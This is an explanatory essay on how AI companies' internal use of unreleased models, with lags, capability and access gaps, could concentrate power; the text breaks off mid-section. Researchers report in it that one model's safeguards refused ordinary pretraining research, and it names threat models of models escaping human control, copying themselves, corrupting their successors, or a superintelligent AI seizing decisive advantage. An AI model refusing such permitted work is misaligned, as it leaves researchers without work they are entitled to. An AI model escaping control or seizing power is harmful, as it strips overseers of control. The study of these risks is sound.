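# How AI companies' use of unreleased models could shift power towards them

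## Internal use before release, and what counts as a gap

Staff at companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use their company's strongest models before anyone outside can. The head start usually lasts weeks or months, and some models are never released. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Most of that work is ordinary, such as writing code and running experiments. However, some researchers worry that a company, or the few people who direct it, could use a model nobody else has to gain power over everyone else, by breaking into computer systems, swaying opinion, making money or building even better models faster.

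### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text (pretraining) and then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants (post-training). Engineers save copies of the model at different points in this process (snapshots). They also keep variants, including a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. At this stage, the main users are the people training the model, who want to check its progress.

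Wider internal use can begin before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one such case, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company kept from the public because it was so good at hacking. After early signs that the model was unusually strong, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before opening an early version to staff at large, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before.

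Staff use new models for AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining the company's computing infrastructure, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls these "privileged tasks" because they shape the developer's next models and the systems that run them. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Some internal tools have no public counterpart. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data for its own engineers.

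Safety testing happens at the same time. In-house teams and invited outsiders, including government bodies, check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, manipulate people or escape human control. Their findings inform the decision about release, but staff may already have been using the model for some time by then.

The company may next make a restricted release, giving access only to chosen partners, customers or governments. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. In a general release, almost anyone can use the model or buy access to it. Cleo Nardo, who writes about outside researchers' access to models, suggests testing for this by asking whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, could use the model. A private deal with one drug company would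 fail that test. Many models skip the restricted stage, and a company can stop after any stage. General release doesn't necessarily end the company's head start, since its staff may already be working with the next model.

### Lag, capability and access

Release lag is the time between the first internal use of a capability level and its general release. It is measured by capability level because a company may shelve one model and later sell another that is just as good. If lag were measured by model, the shelved model's lag would never end, even if the public got an equally capable one within months.

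The capability gap is the difference between what a company's best internal model and the best public model can do at the same time. It depends on both the lag before public release and the pace of progress, so a six-month delay creates only a small gap if models barely improve in that time. The best public model may come from a competitor, so a company can lose its advantage without releasing anything.

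An access gap is a difference in how freely people can use the same model. The difference may lie in safeguards, price, usage limits or the right to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). The *Position Paper* (2024) on model access in AI governance notes that some developers offer the public a chat window while others share the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and that staff, regulators, researchers and the public may each get different access.

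A company's capability gap over the public is easy to confuse with its lead over rivals and its exclusive period. Its lead is how far its best internal model is ahead of other companies' best internal models. If two companies each hold models half a year better than anything on sale, both have a large gap over the public, but neither leads the other, so each could find and repair the software flaws that the other might exploit. The exclusive period is the time during which only one company has a given capability. It ends when a rival catches up, even if the public still doesn't have that capability.

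A capability gap is different from the distance between closed and open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. But a closed model on general release is still public, so a company that released every model the day it was ready could be well ahead of every open-weight model and have no capability gap.

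Finally, slow adoption is a difference in use rather than access. An office that ignores a tool it could already buy lacks the habit or the know-how, so an earlier release would not help it. AI companies' staff probably adopt new models faster than most people, which adds to their advantage in practice, but the remedy is training and time.

### Two measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its researchers collect tasks, largely in software, and record or estimate how long skilled people need for each. They run a model on the whole set, fit a curve of its success rate against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and the model can't be trusted with two-hour tasks because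 it fails about half of them. Delaney and Acharya reported a horizon of around two hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

Horizons have doubled at a roughly steady rate, so a release lag of *L* months makes the internal horizon about 2^(*L*/*D*) times the public one, where *D* is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, a two-month lag gives a factor of about 1.4 and a four-month lag a factor of 2. This estimate assumes that the trend stays steady, and a single unusual model can make it wrong.

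A capability index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is about 50% when the two are equal. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. A model can be scored without results on every benchmark, but fewer results mean a wider margin of error.

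Anthropic runs its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It warns that the results are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, so the difference between the company's figure and a public score can't be treated as the capability gap. Few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models, so the index's estimates are least certain for the models that matter most here.

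### Five causes of unequal access

In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo (2026) lists five causes of unequal access, starting with the one likely to do most harm. Nardo's "outsiders" are safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. All five causes also affect the public, governments and rival companies, which the post leaves out, but the order of harm may differ for them. Non-release and lag create a capability gap, while safeguards, cost and elicitation create an access gap.

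The first case is non-release, where a company never offers its best models to outsiders, or offers them only to partners such as the military or hardware suppliers. Nardo wrote that in late June 2026 the public could not buy the most powerful models at any price, and gave perhaps a 10% chance that the next generation would be the last to reach the public. Companies have since released newer models to the public.

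With deployment lag, the public gets the model, but later. Nardo thinks such lags did little harm before 2026, because successive models were so similar that a few more weeks with the older one hardly mattered. But Nardo guesses that public models will in future trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

Safeguards are more contested. A company may sell a model that refuses certain requests while its own staff use it without refusals. Nardo ranked this low, partly because no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining, but complaints then appeared in the comments. One researcher wrote that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for a team that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. In the discussion of *Model access for third parties* on the forum LessWrong, another reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked anything involving pretraining, even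 on toy models, and suspected a commercial motive. A third had used it for about two million tokens (word fragments) of research on small models without trouble. These anecdotes are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that it depends heavily on the field.

Prices and rate limits can keep people from using a model even when it is formally for sale. Nardo expects prices to rise as models use more chips and as those chips become more valuable for other work, but thinks philanthropists could pay for safety researchers' access if companies charged no markup. Small firms and ordinary citizens have no such backers. When the company uses its own model, it pays to run the chips and gives up the revenue it could have earned by using them to serve customers.

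Elicitation means getting more out of a model by fine-tuning it, rewarding it for success at a particular kind of task, or surrounding it with software that lets it use tools and keep notes. Insiders can do all of this, while outsiders can often do only some of it. Nardo expects the effect to be small, since a model tuned for its makers' work will mostly do well at other people's too. One commenter thinks fine-tuning and access to a model's inner workings matter much more for studying the model than for using it as a worker. Power depends on use, which supports Nardo's low ranking, unless staff tune a model for something that nobody outside is allowed to tune it for, such as hacking.

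### Where the definitions strain

In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the world's leading mathematics competition for school students, and Delaney and Acharya noted that its release was still months away. If staff did not use a model like this in their daily work, there would still be a capability gap, because the company would have something better than the public does. But there would be no internal deployment, and the release lag would not have started. That seems right, because the company would have gained nothing from the model so far, although it could start using it overnight. Benchmark scores of unreleased models can therefore overstate the advantage that a company is getting from them.

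A model open only to partners is harder to classify. Much of the literature defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Read strictly, that definition stops applying once the first partner has access, even though the company's staff use the model exactly as before. Charnock and colleagues drop the exclusivity condition because it would exclude models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also available outside. Without that condition, internal deployment continues through a restricted release, and the release lag runs until general release. Exclusivity then has to be judged separately for each use. Mythos Preview's partners could search for flaws in their own software, and so shared the company's advantage in cyber defence, but their terms gave them no share in the model's use for AI research. *Beware delaying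 public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, likewise does not count such partnerships as public deployment and estimates that they miss most of its benefits.

When a company's staff can use a public model without its refusals, the gap between them and the public is one of access. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, and at first Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. The two may be interchangeable for drafting a contract, but a refusal stops someone trying to break into a computer network just as an inability would, so the access gap works like a capability gap, but only for that task. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, therefore want companies' risk reports on internal use to cover released models that run internally with reduced filters,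 expanded access or enhanced capabilities. However, Nardo points out that a company may keep safeguards on for its own staff if it is worried about disloyal employees or about the model itself.

The hardest case is a company running the same model internally with far more computing power than its customers get. It can let the model think longer about each problem, run thousands of copies at once, or both. Charnock and colleagues note that computing power spent while a model works can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training alone would suggest. They want companies to disclose how they divide their internal computing between models. This is an access gap by definition, because the model is the same, but it will still show up in measures of capability. Anthropic's index, for example, lists different configurations of one model as separate entries and uses the highest-scoring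 one to plot progress. If an outsider with enough money could buy the same result, the gap is a matter of wealth, and large firms and governments can close it. If usage limits prevent the purchase, the company has something nobody else can have, much as if it had kept back a better model.

### The argument about power

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, was an early statement of the concern. Safety policy at the time centred on testing models before public release. METR argued that this suits cars and toys, where the customer bears the main risk, but not a product that can harm the public while its maker still holds it. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, and testing after internal use has begun prevents none of this. METR also wrote that highly capable models might give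 labs "immense amounts of power", and that the public had a right to know what was coming. Its example was an image generator without safeguards, which can easily fool people unless they know it exists and can therefore distrust photographs.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, followed in April 2025 with a long report on the governance of internal deployment, which included a scenario of hidden power concentration. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, which Acharya and Delaney published later that year for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, stressed theft and sabotage by hostile states, along with models that might copy themselves or corrupt their successors. It treats the company mostly as a victim. The risk-reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues also discusses misuse by insiders, but as a threat from employees or contractors with privileged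 access. These two works largely leave out a case that the argument about power includes, in which the company's leaders order the misuse themselves.

Put together from these and later writings, the argument has five premises:

1. AI companies have stronger models than the public does, for long enough and by a wide enough margin to matter.
2. They have them exclusively: for some period one company alone has a given capability, and neither rivals nor governments can match it.
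3. Exclusive use can be turned into lasting gains, advantages won in the exclusive period that remain after others catch up.
4. The difference between internal and public models grows as AI progress speeds up.
5. Existing checks, from the law to a company's own rules and staff, would not stop abuse.

If all five hold, one company, or the few people who direct it, could gain outsized power. The extreme case would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. But a company would have too much power long before that point if, for example, it could secretly read its regulators' email.

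Without the second premise, the public may be far behind, but several companies watch one another. If the third is false, the advantage ends when others catch up. The fourth is not strictly necessary, because a gap of constant size could be enough, but it would make each week of delay more valuable to whoever has the model. Whether the fourth holds depends largely on uplift, meaning how many times faster or more productive people are with a model than without it, and on whether that uplift helps build the next model.

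The fifth premise depends partly on who inside the company has access. When thousands of employees use a model, many people can notice that something is wrong. Both *Beware delaying public deployment* and a commenter on Nardo's post suggest that companies might limit their best models to a small group of staff. Most employees would then have no more access than the public, and the people best placed to object might not know that the model exists.

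## How long and how large the gaps have been

AI companies have often had better models than the public, so the first premise is true at least in a weak form. It is harder to say whether the gaps have been long and large enough to matter. Release lag is measured from the first internal use of a capability level, and companies hardly ever publish that date.

Researchers have to estimate when internal use began from other dates. One is the end of training, which may come weeks before or after staff start using the model for real work. Another is the day outside testers first received the model, which companies often mention in their safety documents. The company must have had the model by then, so the time from that day to public release is a minimum for the gap. This minimum is rough, because testers sometimes get an earlier, weaker version than the one released.

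The table's dates for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck and Anders' *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models. The dates of outside testing come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with Claude's help and only spot-checked. The Mythos Preview dates come from Anthropic.

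| Model or capability | Earliest known date | What happened then | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | End of pretraining | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 | First signs of the research behind it | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | Outside testing began | 13 May 2024 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | METR received a version | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
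| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | OpenAI announced its result | Unclear; a public model did about as well by April 2026 | Up to 9 months after the announcement |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | Outside testing began | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | Apollo Research received a version | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview itself | 24 February 2026 | Wide internal use began | None | No end date |
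| Mythos-level capability | 24 February 2026 | Wide internal use began | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 105 days |

### Models before 2026

The longest lags in the table are among the least certain. OpenAI still had to post-train GPT-4 after August 2022, so its staff presumably did not have the finished model for all seven months. But they probably had a usable version early on, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model that August.

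The length of the gap for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, depends heavily on the starting date. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before the launch. Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy, because rumours about the underlying research, then known as Q-star, had been circulating since November 2023. The early research system was probably weaker than the product, so ten months may be too long, but nine days is certainly too short. The minimums of 11 or 12 days for recent Claude models could be just as misleading.

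Even a chief executive's statement may leave the length of a gap unclear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not make clear which version or which stage of training he meant. So the lag between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

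Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, but never released it and quietly removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites an explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said the model performed well but Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score that model's answers during training. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model once a small one could do most of the same work. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that all three leading companies were disappointed with their recent large training runs, which would be a simpler reason for shelving the model. If SemiAnalysis was right, the public still got much of the model's ability through Sonnet.

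OpenAI's olympiad model is a similar case. OpenAI announced the model's result in July 2025, and it is unclear whether the company ever sold that model under another name. By April 2026, the public GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-based contest for school students. The two exams are different, but by then people outside OpenAI could use a model that was excellent at this kind of mathematics.

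### Claude Mythos Preview

Unusually, Anthropic published the date when it opened Mythos Preview to staff at large, 24 February 2026. It announced the model and offered it to partners 42 days later, on 7 April. On 9 June, 105 days after wide internal use began, it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use.

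There are at least three defensible ways to measure how long the public waited. One is to count the time until the model itself was released. By that measure the wait has no end, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release and later replaced it with Mythos 5 for its partners. By December 2026 the wait would be over nine months and still growing, although hardly anyone would still want the model. Another is to count the time until the public could use an equally capable model, which was 105 days for most kinds of work.

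The capability lag for hacking did not end with Fable 5, because its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those include the ones that matter most to someone planning a cyberattack. However, the public may already have had an alternative from a competitor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and the technology news site The Decoder reported that it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on simulated attacks on company networks. Compared with all companies' public models, the lag in simulated network attacks was at most about two months, unless GPT-5.5's own safeguards stopped people from using that skill.

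The 105-day count starts from the published date of 24 February, when staff received the first early version of the model. The people training it had already been using it, so the count is slightly too short if measured from the first use by anyone in the company. It is too long for the finished model, which came later and whose test scores Anthropic published in April. The count also stops at Fable 5's launch, so it leaves out the model's later suspension.

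A company's staff also keep getting newer models as the public gets access to older ones. Anthropic had finished training a newer model within two months of Fable 5's launch.

### The models of autumn 2026

Much of what is known about Anthropic's newer models comes from METR's November study of AI research inside the company. The study refers to three of them by codename, and The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the months their training ended. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. METR's study also mentions a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

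People learned of OpenAI's unreleased models in other ways, including from mathematical proofs and a graph. In an Axios report of 24 November, employees said that the next models from both companies outperformed anything on sale. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* draw on that report.

| Model | What became public | When | Release status |
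|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended in July | 5 November | Unreleased on 5 November |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended in August or September | 5 November | Unreleased on 5 November |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended in September or October | 5 November | Unreleased on 5 November |
| A research version of Claude | It helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | November | Unreleased on 24 November |
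| OpenAI's mathematics model | It produced proofs for hundreds of problems | October | Unreleased on 24 November |
| OpenAI's next internal model | A point on a graph of pretraining results | 22 November | Unreleased on 22 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had delayed it to meet its safety criteria | 18 November | Overtaken by GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |

Some of these entries may describe the same model. The research version of Claude could be Model 4, for example, and OpenAI's mathematics model could be the one on the graph.

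By 5 November, Anthropic had held Model 2 for at least 97 days, assuming it finished training the model no later than 31 July. That is nearly as long as the whole lag for Mythos-level capability. By the same reasoning, the minimum is 36 days for Model 3 and 5 days for Model 4. These periods start at the end of training, so they equal the release lag only if staff started using the models immediately.

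It is hard to tell what has happened to the three models since. METR either made up the codenames with Anthropic or got them from it, and understood that the company uses different ones internally. If Anthropic sells one of the models under a product name, outsiders may be unable to recognise it.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers could soon use its successor, so the public was probably left behind for only a short time.

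Nearly everything in both tables is there because a company chose to publish it or let outsiders see it. Anthropic invited METR in and gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it also had the right to remove material from the public report and removed a lot. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

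Outsiders who have only a company's own account can misjudge its progress. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The record contains no comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The companies may also have models that nobody has mentioned, and the ones they do mention are probably more impressive than average, so the tables are a poor guide to the typical lag.

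### How much better the unreleased models were

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, and collected scores for two public rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column gives the higher of the two rivals' scores.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Better public rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 93.9% | 80.8% | 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
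| Harder software problems (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 82% | 65.4% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| Very hard expert questions, without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
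| Mathematical proofs (USAMO 2026) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |

The size of the gap depends on which models and subjects are compared. In olympiad mathematics, Mythos Preview was 55 points ahead of Opus 4.6 but only 2.4 points ahead of a model that OpenAI sold to the public. In graduate-level science there was almost no gap. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in software, where it beat the better rival by 20 points on the harder problems. On the easier set it failed about 6% of the time, against 19% for Opus 4.6.

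The software scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers. When Anthropic removed every problem that any of the models might have seen in training, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The comparison with GPT-5.4 on command-line tasks is less exact, because OpenAI used its own specialised software to run the test. Some of Mythos Preview's advantage is in efficiency rather than accuracy. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, it scored only about three points higher than Opus 4.6 but used roughly a fifth as many tokens.

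Time horizons are less useful for measuring this gap. METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, and The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure the model. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discussed this kind of uncertainty shortly before the Mythos announcement. Because 16 hours is well within the range for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview could, on these figures alone, have been several times better or hardly better at all.

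A more striking figure comes from Anthropic's capability index, which suggests that the company made over eight months of progress in two. Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time and fitted two straight lines, one for the period before a chosen model and one for the period after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the speed-up. With the break at Opus 4.6, the index rose by 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 points a year after, a ratio of about 4.3. Two months passed between the release of Opus 4.6 and the Mythos announcement, so:

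2 months × (67.4 / 15.7) ≈ 8.6 months of progress at the old rate

This probably overstates the jump. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line depends on only two models, one of which has wide error bars. The two scores, as read off Anthropic's graph, differ by about 8 points, which is closer to six months of progress. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 lowers the ratio to 1.86, or roughly eight months of progress in four and a half months. Anthropic also warned that a different, equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

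It is also unclear whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the index and caught up. The company might also have used an unsustainably large amount of computing power for this one model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, a hint that it was about five times larger. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line.

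The autumn's unreleased models later made a pure fluke less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this reading failed once the internal models were included. With those models, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times since October 2025. That is near the bottom of Anthropic's range and well below the fourfold speed-up needed to make eight months of progress in two.

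Part of the eight-month gap may reflect Anthropic catching up with other companies, and this is the most important doubt about the gap's size. The eight months are Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's own earlier models. If other companies' public models were already ahead of those, the public was less than eight months behind.

There is even less evidence for OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at around 0.76. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi found that the accompanying graph showed a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between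 GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

That confirms that OpenAI had a better pretrained model, but it is hard to infer from this what the model can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, which the measure ignores. A small difference in log-perplexity can therefore accompany a large difference in capability, and the reverse may also be true.

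### How far ahead insiders' knowledge is

Employees also know things that the public doesn't, and Buck and Anders tried to express this advantage in months. They compared working at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, to owning a crystal ball that shows what an outside researcher will know some months from now. Their median guess was that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. AI company staff they asked gave similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey.

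The estimate covers only information that helps make AI safe and explicitly leaves out the benefit of using the newest models. It ranks knowledge of how companies train models to behave well and handle problems that come up as the most valuable private knowledge. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and technical secrets about how to build them come last. An employee learns these things about one company and has to rely on rumours about the rest.

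The outsider in the comparison is also unusually well informed, with many friends at AI companies, so the gap is probably longer than 2.5 months for most other people. However, 42 days after wide internal use of Mythos Preview began, even casual readers could learn about its capabilities from Anthropic's report. They had to wait another 63 days to use a model of that class.

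## When exclusive use of a better model becomes power

Power here means the ability to get one's way when others resist, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. A company whose staff have a better model than the public for three months will probably get more done, but that isn't the same as having power. A firm that grows rich by selling a better product has influence, but every customer agreed to the sale. It has power over people when it can do things to them that they would have refused.

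Anthropic provided a small example in mid-2026. According to Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the company had a policy that could silently make its product's answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Its power over these users depended on secrecy, because they would not have known why their answers were worse and so could not have objected. When researchers learned of the policy, many criticised it, and Anthropic reversed course.

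### Five conditions

An advantage that lasts only weeks or months becomes power if five conditions hold together:

1. The company has the capability exclusively, or at least nobody who would resist has anything as good.
2. It has enough computing power to run the model at the scale the job requires.
3. It can finish the job before the exclusive period ends.
4. What it gains lasts after others catch up.
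5. Nobody inside or outside the company stops it.

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, but it did not take over the world. Readers debated why in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One thought that the US could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and then dominated everyone. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If that is right, the US had exclusive use of the weapon but not at the necessary scale. It also chose not to try, and it lost its exclusivity when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

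An AI company may wrongly believe it is the only one with a model that good, because its staff can test rivals' public models but not their internal ones. That makes a bold move risky, since a rival with an equally good model could expose or undo it.

Computing power determines how much work the model can do because it limits how many copies can run at once. With too few chips, even a brilliant model would be only as useful as a few brilliant employees. Suppose that each copy does as much in a day as one skilled person. In a 90-day exclusive period, 50 copies would do about 12 years of skilled work, and 50,000 copies would do about 12,000 years.

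Some work doesn't go faster when a company runs more copies of a model. A model can draft a thousand contracts overnight, but the other side still has to sign them, and elections and court hearings take place on fixed dates. Work that needs only computers is the most likely to be finished within a few months of exclusive use.

The gains also differ in how long they last. A company keeps the money it has made even after a rival catches up, and a law it helped to pass stays in force. A secret way into a computer network may stop working as soon as someone repairs the flaw. Checks on the company include courts, regulators, directors, employees who refuse to take part, journalists and competitors.

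The five conditions aren't independent. Secrecy helps a company keep its capability exclusive and avoid checks, and more computing power helps it finish in time. The chance that all five hold could therefore be well above the product of their separate chances, which would be about 3% if each had an even chance. It also depends on the company's aim, since winning one dispute with a regulator takes much less than controlling a country.

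### Ahead of the public, level with rivals

Suppose that three companies, A, B and C, each have an internal model with a time horizon of 40 hours, while the best public model has a time horizon of 20 hours. The table compares this with three other situations, also with invented numbers.

| Situation | A's internal model | B's and C's internal models | Best public model | A compared with the public | A compared with its rivals |
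|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are equal | 40 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours | 2 times | Equal |
| C releases its model | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | Equal | Equal |
| A builds a better model | 80 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours | 4 times | 2 times |
| A builds a better model and C releases | 80 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | 2 times | 2 times |

When C releases its model, A's advantage over the public shrinks or disappears. A's lead over its rivals doesn't change, because that lead shrinks only when one of them builds, copies or steals something better.

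If A, B and C have equally good models, their rivalry protects them from one another better than it protects the public from them. All three could use their models to outwit ordinary investors, for example, and none would have much reason to stop the others. They could also collude. If attack is easier than defence, B may be unable to protect itself even with an equal model. But to dominate B and C, A would need some advantage besides its model, such as far more computing power.

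Public information rarely shows which of these situations is real. In April 2026, for example, people outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not tell whether either company had an internal model that matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### A lead large enough to dominate everyone

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. A project with that advantage might use it to form a "singleton", a single global decision-making body strong enough to solve every major coordination problem, but it might also choose not to. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely to use the advantage than a human group, partly because people are more averse to risk. For example, if trying to take over gave a government an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, it would probably not try.

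His argument depends on the size of the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical cases he looks at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. That lead could be enough if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, since the leader would finish before anyone else had started. It could be enough even if a second project had already begun. For instance, if capability doubled every week, a project four weeks behind would be one-sixteenth as capable.

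In a dissenting view included in Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. The group also gains more by selling the technology than by hiding it, since a technology is more useful when more people use it. In wartime, allies share what they have until only a few competing sides remain. Anyone who expects AI to give one small group a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

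Christiano considered one possible explanation, an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. Even if that raised its output from $1 billion to $10 trillion, it would have only about an eighth of world output at the time. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

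The budget in this example is now out of date because AI companies have grown. Konwinski notes that training one new frontier model costs billions of dollars. A company with a budget of $100 billion a year would need to become 100 times more productive to reach the same $10 trillion, which is still a large increase but much smaller than 10,000 times.

One reader objected that a project needn't outproduce everyone if it can take control of enough armies, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that it would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought governments were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. But he saw some danger if the resources that matter changed suddenly. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's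 resources could find itself with 90%. This could happen only if most people failed to see the change coming, because otherwise they would already have bid up the price of the company's resources.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump. He imagined a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

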